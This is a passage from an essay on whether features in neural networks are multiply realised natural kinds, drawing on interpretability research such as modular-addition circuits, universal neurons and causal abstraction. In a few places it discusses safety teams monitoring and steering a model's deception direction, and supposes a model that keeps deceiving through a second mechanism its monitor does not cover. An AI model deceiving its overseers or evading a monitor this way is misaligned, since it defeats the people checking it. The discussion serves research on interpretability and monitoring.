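Weiskopf argues that some cases pass. His main example is lateral inhibition, in which strongly stimulated cells in the eye suppress their neighbours. Suppose six receptors in a row receive light levels of 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and each outputs its own level minus a quarter of each neighbour's. In the middle of the dark region the output is 10 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 5, and in the middle of the bright region it is 20 − 5 − 5 = 10. At the edge, the last dark receptor outputs 10 − 2.5 − 5 = 2.5 and the first bright one outputs 20 − 2.5 − 5 = 12.5. The contrast is greatest at the edge, which makes the edge easier to detect.

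Horseshoe crabs and mammals both have lateral inhibition, but their eyes produce it in substantially different ways. In the crab, a near-random tangle of fibres connects neighbouring cells, and the chemical messenger is histamine. Mammals have layered retinas with many more types of cell, and they use the messenger GABA as well as direct electrical connections. Engineers have also built silicon retinas that produce lateral inhibition without chemical messengers, so a drug that blocks such messengers would have no effect on them.

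Yet the crab and the mammal share more than the properties that define lateral inhibition. Both perceive Mach bands, which are illusory light and dark stripes at the ends of a gradual change in brightness. The standard theory is that lateral inhibition causes them. If so, a biologist who finds lateral inhibition in another species has some reason to expect Mach bands there too, whatever the wiring. Kim and Shapiro thought multiple realisation would rule out this kind of inference.

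Weiskopf acknowledges that the standard theory of Mach bands may be wrong. Simple models of lateral inhibition have trouble explaining why the bands don't seem to appear at sharp edges, which is where the row of six receptors would produce them. He replies that lateral inhibition would still have several realisers. That is true, but the case that it is a kind would be weaker, because Mach bands were his main example of something an observer can infer from it.

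In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different worry, that philosophers make multiple realisation look common by describing mental states coarsely and brains finely. Philosophers use the single word "pain" for both humans and octopuses, but describe their brains in much more detail. Weiskopf answers that mixing coarse and fine descriptions is legitimate when each has its own use in explanation. For example, a researcher who knows only that some cells inhibit their neighbours can list the mechanisms that might be responsible and rule them out one at a time. The worry still matters for neural networks because "curve detector" is a coarse description and a list of weights is an extremely fine one. Comparing descriptions this different will make almost any feature look multiply realised.

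Another of Weiskopf's examples shows how easily the number of realisers can be inflated. Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated the three-neuron circuit that controls a digestive rhythm in lobsters, varying the connections between the neurons. About a fifth of the simulated circuits had a broadly realistic rhythm, and 452,516 passed a stricter comparison with real lobsters. (Weiskopf gives the total as two million, but his percentages imply about 20 million.) Many of the successful circuits may differ only slightly in the strength of their connections, so it would be a mistake to count each one as a separate realiser. Similarly, two networks with different weights may work in the same way.

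Weiskopf also proposes a more permissive standard, by which a functional category is a kind if it plays an important part in many well-supported models. He counts short-term memory buffers as a kind for this reason, though he doubts that many generalizations hold of all of them. He would also count the units and weights of artificial networks as psychological kinds if models built from them explain enough of cognition. This standard may describe how psychologists use categories, but a safety team with a deception monitor needs a stronger one, because a category can be useful in many models without supporting inferences from one network to another.

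### Studying the realisers

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, accept that mental states may be multiply realisable but deny that researchers can ignore a kind's realisers just because it has many. They distinguish two senses in which psychology might be autonomous. Ontological autonomy means that kinds of mental state are not identical to kinds of brain state. They think multiple realisability supports this, given plausible premises such as Fodor's about wild disjunctions. Methodological autonomy means that psychologists can and must study the mind without studying the brain. McGrath and Russin argue that this doesn't follow from multiple realisability.

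They illustrate the difference with chess, which people can play with plastic pieces, on a computer, or with coconuts in the sand. No physical property makes something a pawn, so someone who knows the rules can ignore what the pieces are made of. But the pieces' physical properties would help an observer who had to work out the rules by watching games. If the eight pieces in the front row were identical, the observer could guess that they all move alike. A set of coconuts might not offer this clue, but that is no reason to ignore it in sets that do.

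McGrath and Russin argue that both sides of the debate mistakenly assume that multiple realisation makes the realisers irrelevant to psychology. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn dismissed neural networks as, at best, implementations of the symbolic programs that psychologists should be studying. Bechtel and Mundale argued that because neuroscience has helped psychologists, mental states are not multiply realised.

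Interpretability researchers are like the observer who doesn't know the rules. Even if the features they are looking for are higher-level kinds, the weights may be among the best clues to what those features are. How useful the weights are depends on whether researchers can interpret them, and multiple realisability doesn't settle that.

### A test for networks

These arguments suggest a two-part test for a feature that seems to occur in different forms in different networks. First, the forms must differ in ways that affect how they perform the function. Second, findings about one form that don't follow from the feature's definition must also hold for the others.

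Suppose three networks each calculate the gap between two positive numbers, a and b. Network A adds the outputs of two neurons, ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). For the inputs 5 and 2, this gives 3 + 0 = 3. Network B is the same except that the weights into both neurons are twice as large and the weights out of them are half as large. For the same inputs, its neurons output 6 and 0, and half their sum is 3. Network C has three neurons, which output ReLU(a − b), a and b, and calculates the gap as 2 × ReLU(a − b) − a + b. For 5 and 2 this is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3, and for 2 and 5 it is 0 − 2 + 5 = 3.

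All the weights in B differ from those in A, but the method is the same, so B is like a corkscrew in another color. An intervention shows that C uses a different method. Setting the first neuron to zero when the inputs are 5 and 2 changes the result from 3 to 0 in A and B, but from 3 to −3 in C. A and B are therefore the same realiser of the gap, and C is a different one.

Whether the gap is a kind depends on what A and C have in common besides calculating it, since that is how we picked them out. Suppose later layers in each network use the gap to judge whether two numbers are "similar", and adding 1 to the gap in A often changes the answer from "similar" to "different". If the same intervention has the same effect in C, the finding carries over from one realiser to another. The result of removing the first neuron doesn't carry over, so the gap would support some inferences and not others.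 If nothing carried over except the definition, researchers would do better to treat the gap in A and the gap in C as two features.

A feature can fail the first part of the test and still be a kind. If every network calculated the gap as A and B do, the gap would not be multiply realised, but findings about it might still carry over from one network to another. Researchers can also get a misleadingly good result on inference if all the networks they study use one method. A thousand networks that work like A would provide no evidence about C, just as the gemmologists could learn nothing about nephrite from their jadeite.

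## Do different networks realise the same features in different ways?

Two networks can have quite different weights and still work in the same way, as networks A and B did when they calculated the gap between two numbers. Every trained network has a vast number of such equivalents. A researcher who wants to know whether networks realise features differently must therefore first set aside differences in weights that don't change how a network works.

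### Weights that differ without consequence

If a network has one layer of ten neurons between its inputs and its output, an engineer can list those neurons in 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orders. As long as each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, every order gives the same output for every input, even though the stored lists of weights look unrelated.

Rescaling, which is how network B differed from A, produces more twins. A ReLU neuron with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 has the same effect on the next layer as one with weights of 4 and 1.5. Infinitely many other pairs also work, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z) for any positive c. Some networks lack this second symmetry. The neurons in GPT-2, an early language model, can still change places, but they can't be rescaled this way because they use a smooth function called GeLU. Doubling GeLU's input from 1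 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.84 to about 1.95.

Neither the reordered twin nor the rescaled twin passes Shapiro and Polger's test for multiple realisation. A neuron's position in the list doesn't affect the calculation. Rescaling changes the neuron's activation, but the outgoing weight cancels the change.

The two rescaled versions of the trained network calculate the same thing by the same steps, though a researcher can still tell the neurons apart. Adding 1 to the activation raises the next layer's input by 3 in the first version and by 1.5 in the second, so steering both by the same amount gives different results. Adding 2 in the second version has the same effect as adding 1 in the first. Many training methods also penalise the sum of the squared weights, which favours the first version because its sum is 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 16 + 2.25 = 18.25 for the second.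 These differences come from the researcher's choice of units and from the history of training.

This surplus detail is a difficulty for the view that weights are a network's sparse properties because they form its minimal base. The list of weights includes a 2 and a 3, but the output depends on them only through their product, 6. A defender of the lowest level could replace the list with an unordered collection of neurons and the products of their incoming and outgoing weights. That seems fair, and these quantities are no higher-level than weights. So the symmetries don't favour directions or circuits, but they show that a single weight on its own is a poor candidate for a sparse property.

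The seventh neuron in one network has no special connection with the seventh neuron in another, so researchers can't compare two networks simply by pairing neurons in the same position. They have to match parts by function instead.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is the best-studied case in which networks seem to use different methods for the same task. Sums wrap round like the hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59 and worked out how the networks did it.

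Many of the networks turn each number into a point on a circle. On a 12-hour dial, the number a sits at an angle of 30° × a. More generally, the angle is wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 5 on the 12-hour dial, consecutive numbers are 150° apart instead of 30°. The coordinates of the point are (cos wa, sin wa).

The clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the two angles. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each candidate answer c then gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

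The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4, since 6 + 10 = 16, and both midpoints are on the line through 2 and 8. The same is true of every other pair that adds up to 4, so the line on which the midpoint falls gives the answer. Finding the line takes only absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can supply, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The score for c is approximately

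|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The method's weakness is the extra factor, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. The numbers 5 and 11 are opposite each other, as are 6 and 12, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ.

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks that differed in their attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions in its input. One had fixed attention, and the other could vary its attention and so multiply. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for about 75%. They also measured how far the correct answer's score depended on the difference between a and b, on a scale where 0 means the difference fully determines the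 score and 1 means it is irrelevant. The result was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the other. In further networks, with attention ranging from fixed to fully variable, they saw a fairly sharp switch from pizza to clock, which occurred at a higher level of variability in wider networks.

Some networks used neither method. Only 34% of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks met their strict criterion for a circle, and among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of those for later study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nonetheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

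The clock and pizza algorithms look like a good case of multiple realisation. The clock multiplies and the pizza takes absolute values, and only the pizza has trouble with opposite numbers. Two pizza networks may still differ in detail. A pizza network has to double an angle to get from the line to the answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues confirmed this doubling by trying every input, but did not work out how the neurons achieved it.

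### One algorithm or several?

Two papers from 2025, with several authors in common, dispute that the circuits are really so different. They do so on separate grounds.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the supposed clocks are largely pizzas. They looked at the first layer of neurons after attention, before the application of ReLU, where each neuron's value is roughly the sum of two waves:

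cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

If the shifts φ and ψ are equal within every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons' joint activity forms a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints that a pizza network uses. If the shifts are independent, it forms a torus, a doughnut-like surface in four dimensions. In a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues released, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in a group of neurons, as a disc requires. In a network without attention that received the two numbers side by side, four directions each accounted for about a quarter of the variation, so it had learned a torus.

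The same result held in hundreds of further networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded which inputs made each neuron most active and compared the distributions using a measure that equals 0 when two distributions are identical. Fixed-attention and variable-attention networks were only about 0.02 apart. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

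That may be too strong. The two networks that Zhong and colleagues examined have similar first layers, but they differed a good deal in how far their final scores depended on the difference between a and b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared later layers and found the two designs nearly identical there as well, but they compared shapes, such as whether the activity forms a disc or a ring. Two rings can have the same shape in this sense even if the scores vary more around one than around the other.

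They also count the torus as essentially the same structure, because the disc is a linear projection of it. This is a looser kind of sameness, since 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 are at different points on the torus but at the same point on the disc. A method for reading from the torus which number came first would therefore not work on the disc.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, look for similarities between networks in how they combine their frequencies. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90. For example, the numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number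 up to 90 on both lists.

A wave can pick out a group of candidates in much the same way. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 that peaks at 0 also peaks at every multiple of 6. Modulo 67, a prime, no such exact groups exist. But the wave's heights at 0, 6 and 12 are 1, 0.996 and 0.982, so a neuron with this wave responds almost equally to the three numbers. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. In their account, clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all use several frequencies. Each frequency narrows the answer to an approximate coset, and the correct answer is where the cosets overlap.

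They trained networks of one to four layers and replaced the neurons with fitted waves. In networks without attention, this could preserve perfect accuracy in every layer. Networks with attention needed an additional type of wave after the first layer. Under their theory, the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. The counts from clocks, pizzas and networks without attention closely fit a logarithmic curve.

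The frequency counts are the more impressive result. The proof that neurons pick out approximate cosets applies to anything with a wave-like response, a point acknowledged in the paper's appendix. Finding approximate cosets in every network therefore adds little once we know the neurons are waves. The number of frequencies doesn't follow from the neurons being waves, yet a finding about it in clocks carries over to pizzas. The exception is networks with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding (the stage that turns each number into a point), which use every available frequency, or 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

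So the networks share an overall strategy but differ in how they process each frequency. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search procedure that one programmer writes with a linked list and another with a queue. A stricter test would be whether interventions on the abstract strategy have the same effects as corresponding interventions on each network, a relation called causal abstraction. For now, "uses a few frequencies" looks like a kind that covers all these designs, but it would be risky to extend a finding about errors on opposite numbers beyond pizza networks.

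### Neurons that recur between training runs

Modular addition is unusual because researchers know the task completely. With language models, they have often started by asking whether repeating the training produces the same parts.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found the neuron whose activations correlated best with it in each of the other models. Correlation suits this comparison because reordering neurons or rescaling their activations doesn't change it. As a baseline, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, to measure how well a neuron matches arbitrary directions. They counted a neuron as universal if its average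 correlation with its best matches exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) in a medium-sized GPT-2 passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, and about 4.2% in the small GPT-2. The neurons that passed were mostly easy to interpret. Some responded to a single letter, others to a comma in the previous token or to medical text. The conditions were favourable, since all five models had the same architecture and training data. Gurnee and colleagues took the result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most behaviour.

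Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of the neurons universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. They compared models two at a time instead of averaging, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The share also depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 gives a final share of 11.33%, and raising it to 0.6 gives 2.41%.

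Nandan and colleagues also report that ablating all the universal neurons disrupted the models' predictions, while ablating all the others changed them little. That would mean the other neurons, about 94% of the total, together contribute little, which is surprising enough to need independent confirmation.

A low share of matching neurons doesn't show that the networks have different features. Suppose that one network has a neuron for French text and another for legal text, and that a second network spreads the same two features over a pair of neurons, each responding to a mixture. The features would be the same, but they would lie along directions in the second network and no neuron in it would be a clean match. (Sparse autoencoders look for such directions, though they don't reliably find the same ones twice.)

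The networks may also not be doing quite the same thing, in which case differences inside them are not multiple realisation. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word predictions of models that differed only in their seed. Early in training the predictions quickly became more alike, then moved apart. The predictions of larger models slowly converged again, but those of smaller models never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words and content words.

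Types of neuron recur across networks more reliably than individual neurons do. In all five medium-sized models, Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons promoting a particular set of words become increasingly common after the halfway point of the network, and that neurons suppressing particular words take over near the final layers. Five Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, showed largely the same pattern. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports striking agreement across four seeds, judged by eye, in large-scale maps of how a model's components respond to different tokens. A researcher who has studied one model can therefore make a reasonable guess about what sorts of neurons another will have and where, but can't say which neuron does what.

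### Do larger models converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared whole layers rather than single neurons. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if one learns from images and another from text. One of their measures takes each item's nearest neighbours, the items a model represents as most similar to it, and averages the share that two models have in common. For example, if an image model places a photo of a wolf among the ten nearest neighbours of a photo of a husky, and a text model does the same with the captions, the two models share that neighbour.

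If sparse properties ground real similarities, models that have found the same properties should agree about which things are alike. Culcu (2025) similarly infers in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* that if networks discover real patterns, we should expect them to converge across architectures. Inferring from convergence that networks have discovered real patterns is less safe, since two models might agree only because they learned from similar data.

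The evidence for convergence is also weaker than it looked. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show that model size alone can raise similarity scores. On some measures, the similarity expected by chance grows with the number of neurons in a layer relative to the number of test items. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the larger models would get a higher best score even if every match were due to chance.

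Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that captions no longer go with their images, and recalculate the best score many times. They count only the excess over what shuffling typically produces as similarity. With this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared on global measures, which compare numerical similarities among all the items. Models still agreed on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how near they were. The researchers instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge only on local neighbourhoods.

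In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) reply that the measures in this comparison differ in more than scale. The local measure uses only which items are related, whereas the global ones depend on numerical distances or similarities. They therefore built a global measure that also compares only which items are related. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network, and counted the links that two models had in common. After the same correction, agreement still generally rose with the models' capacity. It weakened at both scales when they also required the lengths of the links to match.

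How much it weakens depends on how strict the requirement is. You and colleagues multiply each shared link by

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link keeps about 91% of its value when τ = 1, but less than 0.01% when τ = 0.01. Even a 1% difference costs it about 63% of its value at the second setting. Models with broadly similar geometry would fail such a test, so the result is better evidence that relations converge than that distances are unrelated.

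This convergence doesn't identify the vehicles, the structures in each network that carry the content. Rotating a layer's activations turns every neuron into a mixture of the original neurons but preserves the distances between inputs, and therefore which inputs are neighbours. Two models could therefore have exactly the same pattern of similarity between inputs without having any neuron in common. Convergence supports the idea that networks represent similar content, and gives a researcher some reason to look for a feature's counterpart in another model, but it doesn't show what form the counterpart will take.

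### Self-repair within one network

A single network can also perform one function in several ways. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied used three main circles with different frequencies. It got 32.8% of its answers right with only one circle and 91.4% with all three, because each circle is unreliable for different pairs of numbers. These copies of the algorithm all run at once. In other cases, a replacement mechanism becomes active only after the original is damaged.

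In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in a language model while it recalled facts. Later layers often changed their output and restored much of the lost effect. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random and might be expected to encourage backups.

Self-repair seems to undermine causal analysis. Researchers often judge a component's importance by ablating it, but if a later layer compensates for the loss, the output barely changes and the component appears to do nothing. Philosophers discuss the same problem using cases in which a second assassin would have fired if the first had not. The first assassin's shot caused the death, even though the victim would have died without it.

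Researchers can address this by controlling what the later layers do. Suppose an early component adds 4 to the score of the right word. A later backup adds nothing while the early component works, but adds 3 when that component is missing. Ablating the early component lowers the score by only 1, which is the total effect of the ablation. If researchers also hold the backup at its original value of 0, the score falls by 4, which is the component's direct effect. The difference between the two effects measures the repair. So a small total effect is poor evidence that a component does nothing, but researchers can still find out what the component does.

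Self-repair can happen without a backup. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that suppressing neurons near the end of a language model help to explain it. Suppose a late neuron reduces any score above 5 to 5, so a score of 10 comes out as 5. If ablating an earlier component lowers the score by 4, the late neuron receives 6, which also comes out as 5. No other component has replaced the ablated one, and the late neuron has less to suppress. A researcher can tell the two cases apart by ablating only the late component. Removing the suppressing neuron raises the score from 5 to 10, whereas removing an idle backup changes nothing unless the early component is also missing.

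A true backup could be multiple realisation inside one network, but only if it works in a different way. Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that respond to the same word as another neuron in the same model, but these may be little more than duplicates. They note that such redundancy complicates studies that rely on ablation. Testing components together helps but takes many tests, since 100 components make 4,950 pairs. More generally, activations can change while behaviour stays the same. If a safety team removes a model's deception direction and the model still deceives, the direction may have caused the deception before it was removed, and the team should look for a second mechanism that its monitor doesn't cover.

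## Can a higher-level feature cause anything its neurons do not?

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing the activations of its neurons, and those activations, together with the weights, already determine the output. When a safety team steers a model along a deception direction and the model becomes more honest, the direction seems to influence the behaviour, but perhaps the neurons do all the causing and the direction is only a convenient description of them. If so, directions and other higher-level features would not fill one of the main roles that Schaffer gives sparse properties, which is to account for what causes what.

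### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim raised the same problem for minds. If the state of someone's brain is enough to make her arm move, her desire to wave seems to have no work left to do. The argument carries over to networks. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs 1 if their sum is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. On some input the activations are (2, 0), so the output is 1. Kim's reasoning then runs as follows:

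1. The activations (2, 0), together with the weights, are enough to make the output 1.
2. The sum's being at least 2 is not the same thing as the activations' being (2, 0), because (1, 1) and (0, 2) also have a sum of 2.
3. If one thing is enough to cause an output, nothing else causes it too, unless the two causes are independent, as when two assassins fire at once and either shot would have been fatal.
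4. The sum is not independent of the activations.
5. So the sum's being at least 2 does not cause the output.

The exclusion argument applies within a single network on a single input, whereas Kim's argument about jade concerned whether findings about one realiser apply to another.

The argument is weaker against directions than against features that discard detail. The values along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 together determine the activations of both neurons, so they also determine the output. Someone who began with the two directions could therefore use premise 3 to conclude that neuron 1 causes nothing. The argument can't be reversed this way for a feature such as whether the two activations sum to at least 2, because knowing that they do isn't enough to work out the activations. The argument could also be used against neurons, because the electric charges in a chip determine their activations.

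Most replies reject premise 3. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, point out that explanations at the same level tend to compete, but explanations at different levels need not. If lightning started a bushfire, a discarded match probably did not, but climate change can still help explain the fire. Kim could accept this and answer that his argument is about causation, not explanation. A better reply has to identify something about the output that depends on the sum and not on the particular activations.

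### Proportionality

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed in 1992 that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning it includes enough to bring the effect about and no unnecessary detail. In his best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet card. The card's being scarlet was enough, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one, so the card's being red is a better answer to what caused the pecking. Its being coloured is too general, because the pigeon ignores blue.

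The two neurons have nine possible states, with these outputs:

| | Neuron 2 at 0 | Neuron 2 at 1 | Neuron 2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 at 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Moving from (2, 0) to (0, 2) or (1, 1) changes both neurons but not the output. The nine states form 36 pairs. In 18 of them, both states give the same output. In the other 18, one state has a sum of at least 2 and the other does not. Changing whether the sum reaches 2 therefore always changes the output, and nothing else does. "The activations were (2, 0)" is like "scarlet", and "the sum was at least 2" is like "red". "At least one neuron was active" is like "coloured", since it is also true of (1, 0), which gives an output of 0.

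Whether this answers Kim depends on what causation is. If a cause has to produce its effect through some process, such as signals passing from one neuron to the next, a defender of the exclusion argument can say that the neurons produce the output and the sum merely summarises them. If a cause is whatever makes a difference to the effect, the sum has a good claim to be a cause, because whether the output is 0 or 1 depends only on whether the sum reaches 2. The difference-making account is more useful for interpretability, since researchers want to know what would change a model's behaviour.

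### Interventions and conditional irrelevance

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation develops the idea of difference-making. Roughly, X causes Y if there are circumstances in which an intervention on X would change Y. Both the neurons and the sum meet this condition. Lowering neuron 1 from 2 to 0 when neuron 2 is at 0 changes the output, and so does raising the sum from 1 to 2. A feature can therefore be a cause without displacing its neurons as causes. In *Explanatory autonomy*, Woodward (2018) treats proportionality as one way true causal claims can differ in explanatory value. Another is stability, the extent to which a causal relation survives changes in background conditions.

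A follower of Kim might demand a stricter test, which would mean holding both neurons fixed, changing only the sum, and seeing whether the output changes. This is impossible, because activations of (2, 0) always add up to 2. Interventionists can reply that a test that is impossible even in principle is no evidence that the sum isn't a cause. But they also require that an intervention on a variable not directly change other causes of the outcome, and any intervention on the sum changes at least one neuron. They can make an exception for variables that determine the sum by definition, though Kim's followers may think the exception assumes what they dispute.

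Woodward's notion of conditional irrelevance describes more precisely what the sum contributes. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on his article, explains that lower-level details matter in general, but some stop mattering once we take the higher-level facts into account. If all nine states are equally likely, the output is 1 with probability 2/3. Learning that neuron 1 is at 0 lowers this to 1/3, and learning that it is at 2 raises it to 1, so neuron 1 is relevant. But if we know that the sum is at least 2, the output must be 1, and learning neuron 1's activation adds no information about it. Likewise, interventions that keep the sum at 2 or above do not change the output.

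So on a single input, the neurons explain every effect of the sum. Across many inputs, the sum marks where the output changes, which no particular pair of activations does. This causal contribution is modest, but it is all that the causality role requires of a sparse property.

A feature can make the individual neurons irrelevant to one effect but not to another. If the network has a second output that equals neuron 1 minus neuron 2, that output is 2 for (2, 0) and −2 for (0, 2). The sum is 2 in both cases, so the individual neurons still matter to the second output even when the sum is known. A natural kind should support many inferences, so a feature is a better candidate if it makes the individual neurons irrelevant to a wide range of later calculations, rather than to a single output.

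### Which variables are allowed?

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that interventionism gives these results only if something limits the choice of variables. Without a limit, she says, it either fails to rank high-level explanations above low-level ones or recommends explanations so high-level that they are almost vacuous.

Both problems can arise with the two neurons. Suppose a researcher defines a variable with only two values, (2, 0) and (0, 0). Changing it always changes the output, so it is as proportional as the sum, even though its values are exact descriptions of the two neurons. She could exclude it by requiring a variable to cover all nine states. But if a third neuron can also switch the output to 1, the variable that matches the output exactly becomes "either the sum is at least 2 or neuron 3 is active". If a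 hardware fault can also switch the output on, the variable has to include that as well, and the explanation ends up close to "the output was 1 because something made it 1".

Joining alternatives in this way also produces groupings like "gold or rubber", which don't support inferences from one member to another. Proportionality can help researchers choose between variables that already seem reasonable, such as a pair of activations and their sum, but it can't determine which variables are reasonable.

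### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a mathematical version of the claim that a higher-level description gets a network's causes right. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it is for a system to carry out an algorithm. They treat the network, L, and the algorithm, H, as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. A translation τ turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

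τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i))

where Run(L, i) is the state that the network reaches after intervention i. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm.

H could output the value of a single variable, S, which is 1 if the two neurons sum to at least 2 and 0 otherwise. Suppose i sets the neurons to (1, 0). The network then outputs 0, and its state translates into S = 0 with an output of 0. The matching intervention on H sets S to 0, so H also outputs 0. If S instead recorded whether neuron 1 is at 2, the two results could differ. Setting the neurons to (0, 2) makes the network output 1, but H would have S = 0 and output 0.

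*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't by itself locate the algorithm's variables in the network. A stricter relation, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own group of neurons, with no neuron in two groups.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from research on animal cognition. An animal sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the relation within one pair, "same" or "different", also holds within the other. People and chimpanzees can do this, while pigeons have not managed it. An obvious algorithm judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgments. For inputs of 0 or 1, a small hand-built network can do the same. As in network A, one pair of neurons, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), gives the gap between the first two inputs, g₁. Another pair does this for x₃ and x₄, giving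 g₂. Later neurons calculate

ReLU(|g₁ − g₂| − 0.99(g₁ + g₂))

which is 0 if both gaps are 0 or both are 1, and 0.01 otherwise. An output of 0 therefore means that the two pairs show the same relation.

Researchers test a match like this with interchange interventions, in which they copy activations from a run on one input into a run on another and make the corresponding swap in the algorithm. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair is the same and the second is different, so the network outputs 0.01. On (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair is different, and its two neurons have activations of 0 and 1. Copying those activations into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1) makes both gaps 1, and the output falls to 0. The algorithm gives the corresponding answer, because changing its value for the first pair from "same" to "different" makes the values for the two pairs equal.

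The usual score is the percentage of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes this score as a measure of approximate abstraction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) counts 100% as exact abstraction and anything lower as approximate. If there are only two possible outputs, a score of 50% may be no better than guessing.

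Trained networks are rarely as tidy as hand-built ones. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same-or-different task, they found no groups of neurons that matched the algorithm's intermediate judgments, but they did find a match after rotating the layer's axes. The rotation replaces neurons with directions, so this result is evidence that directions can have causal roles that no group of neurons has on its own.

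*Causal Abstraction* (2023) includes interventions of this kind in its general theory. A researcher applies a reversible translation to a layer's activations, replaces some of the translated values, and translates back. Distributed alignment search trains the translation to make the network's outputs after interchange interventions match those of the algorithm. This training makes the method powerful, but a good match could result from the translation itself.

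### The threat of triviality

Philosophers have worried about such matches for decades. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that on a naive definition of computation, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because someone can always invent a mapping from the object's states to the program's. David Chalmers and others replied that the mapping must also preserve causal structure. Causal abstraction meets that demand, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a similar problem returns if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task:

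1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as sentences do.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
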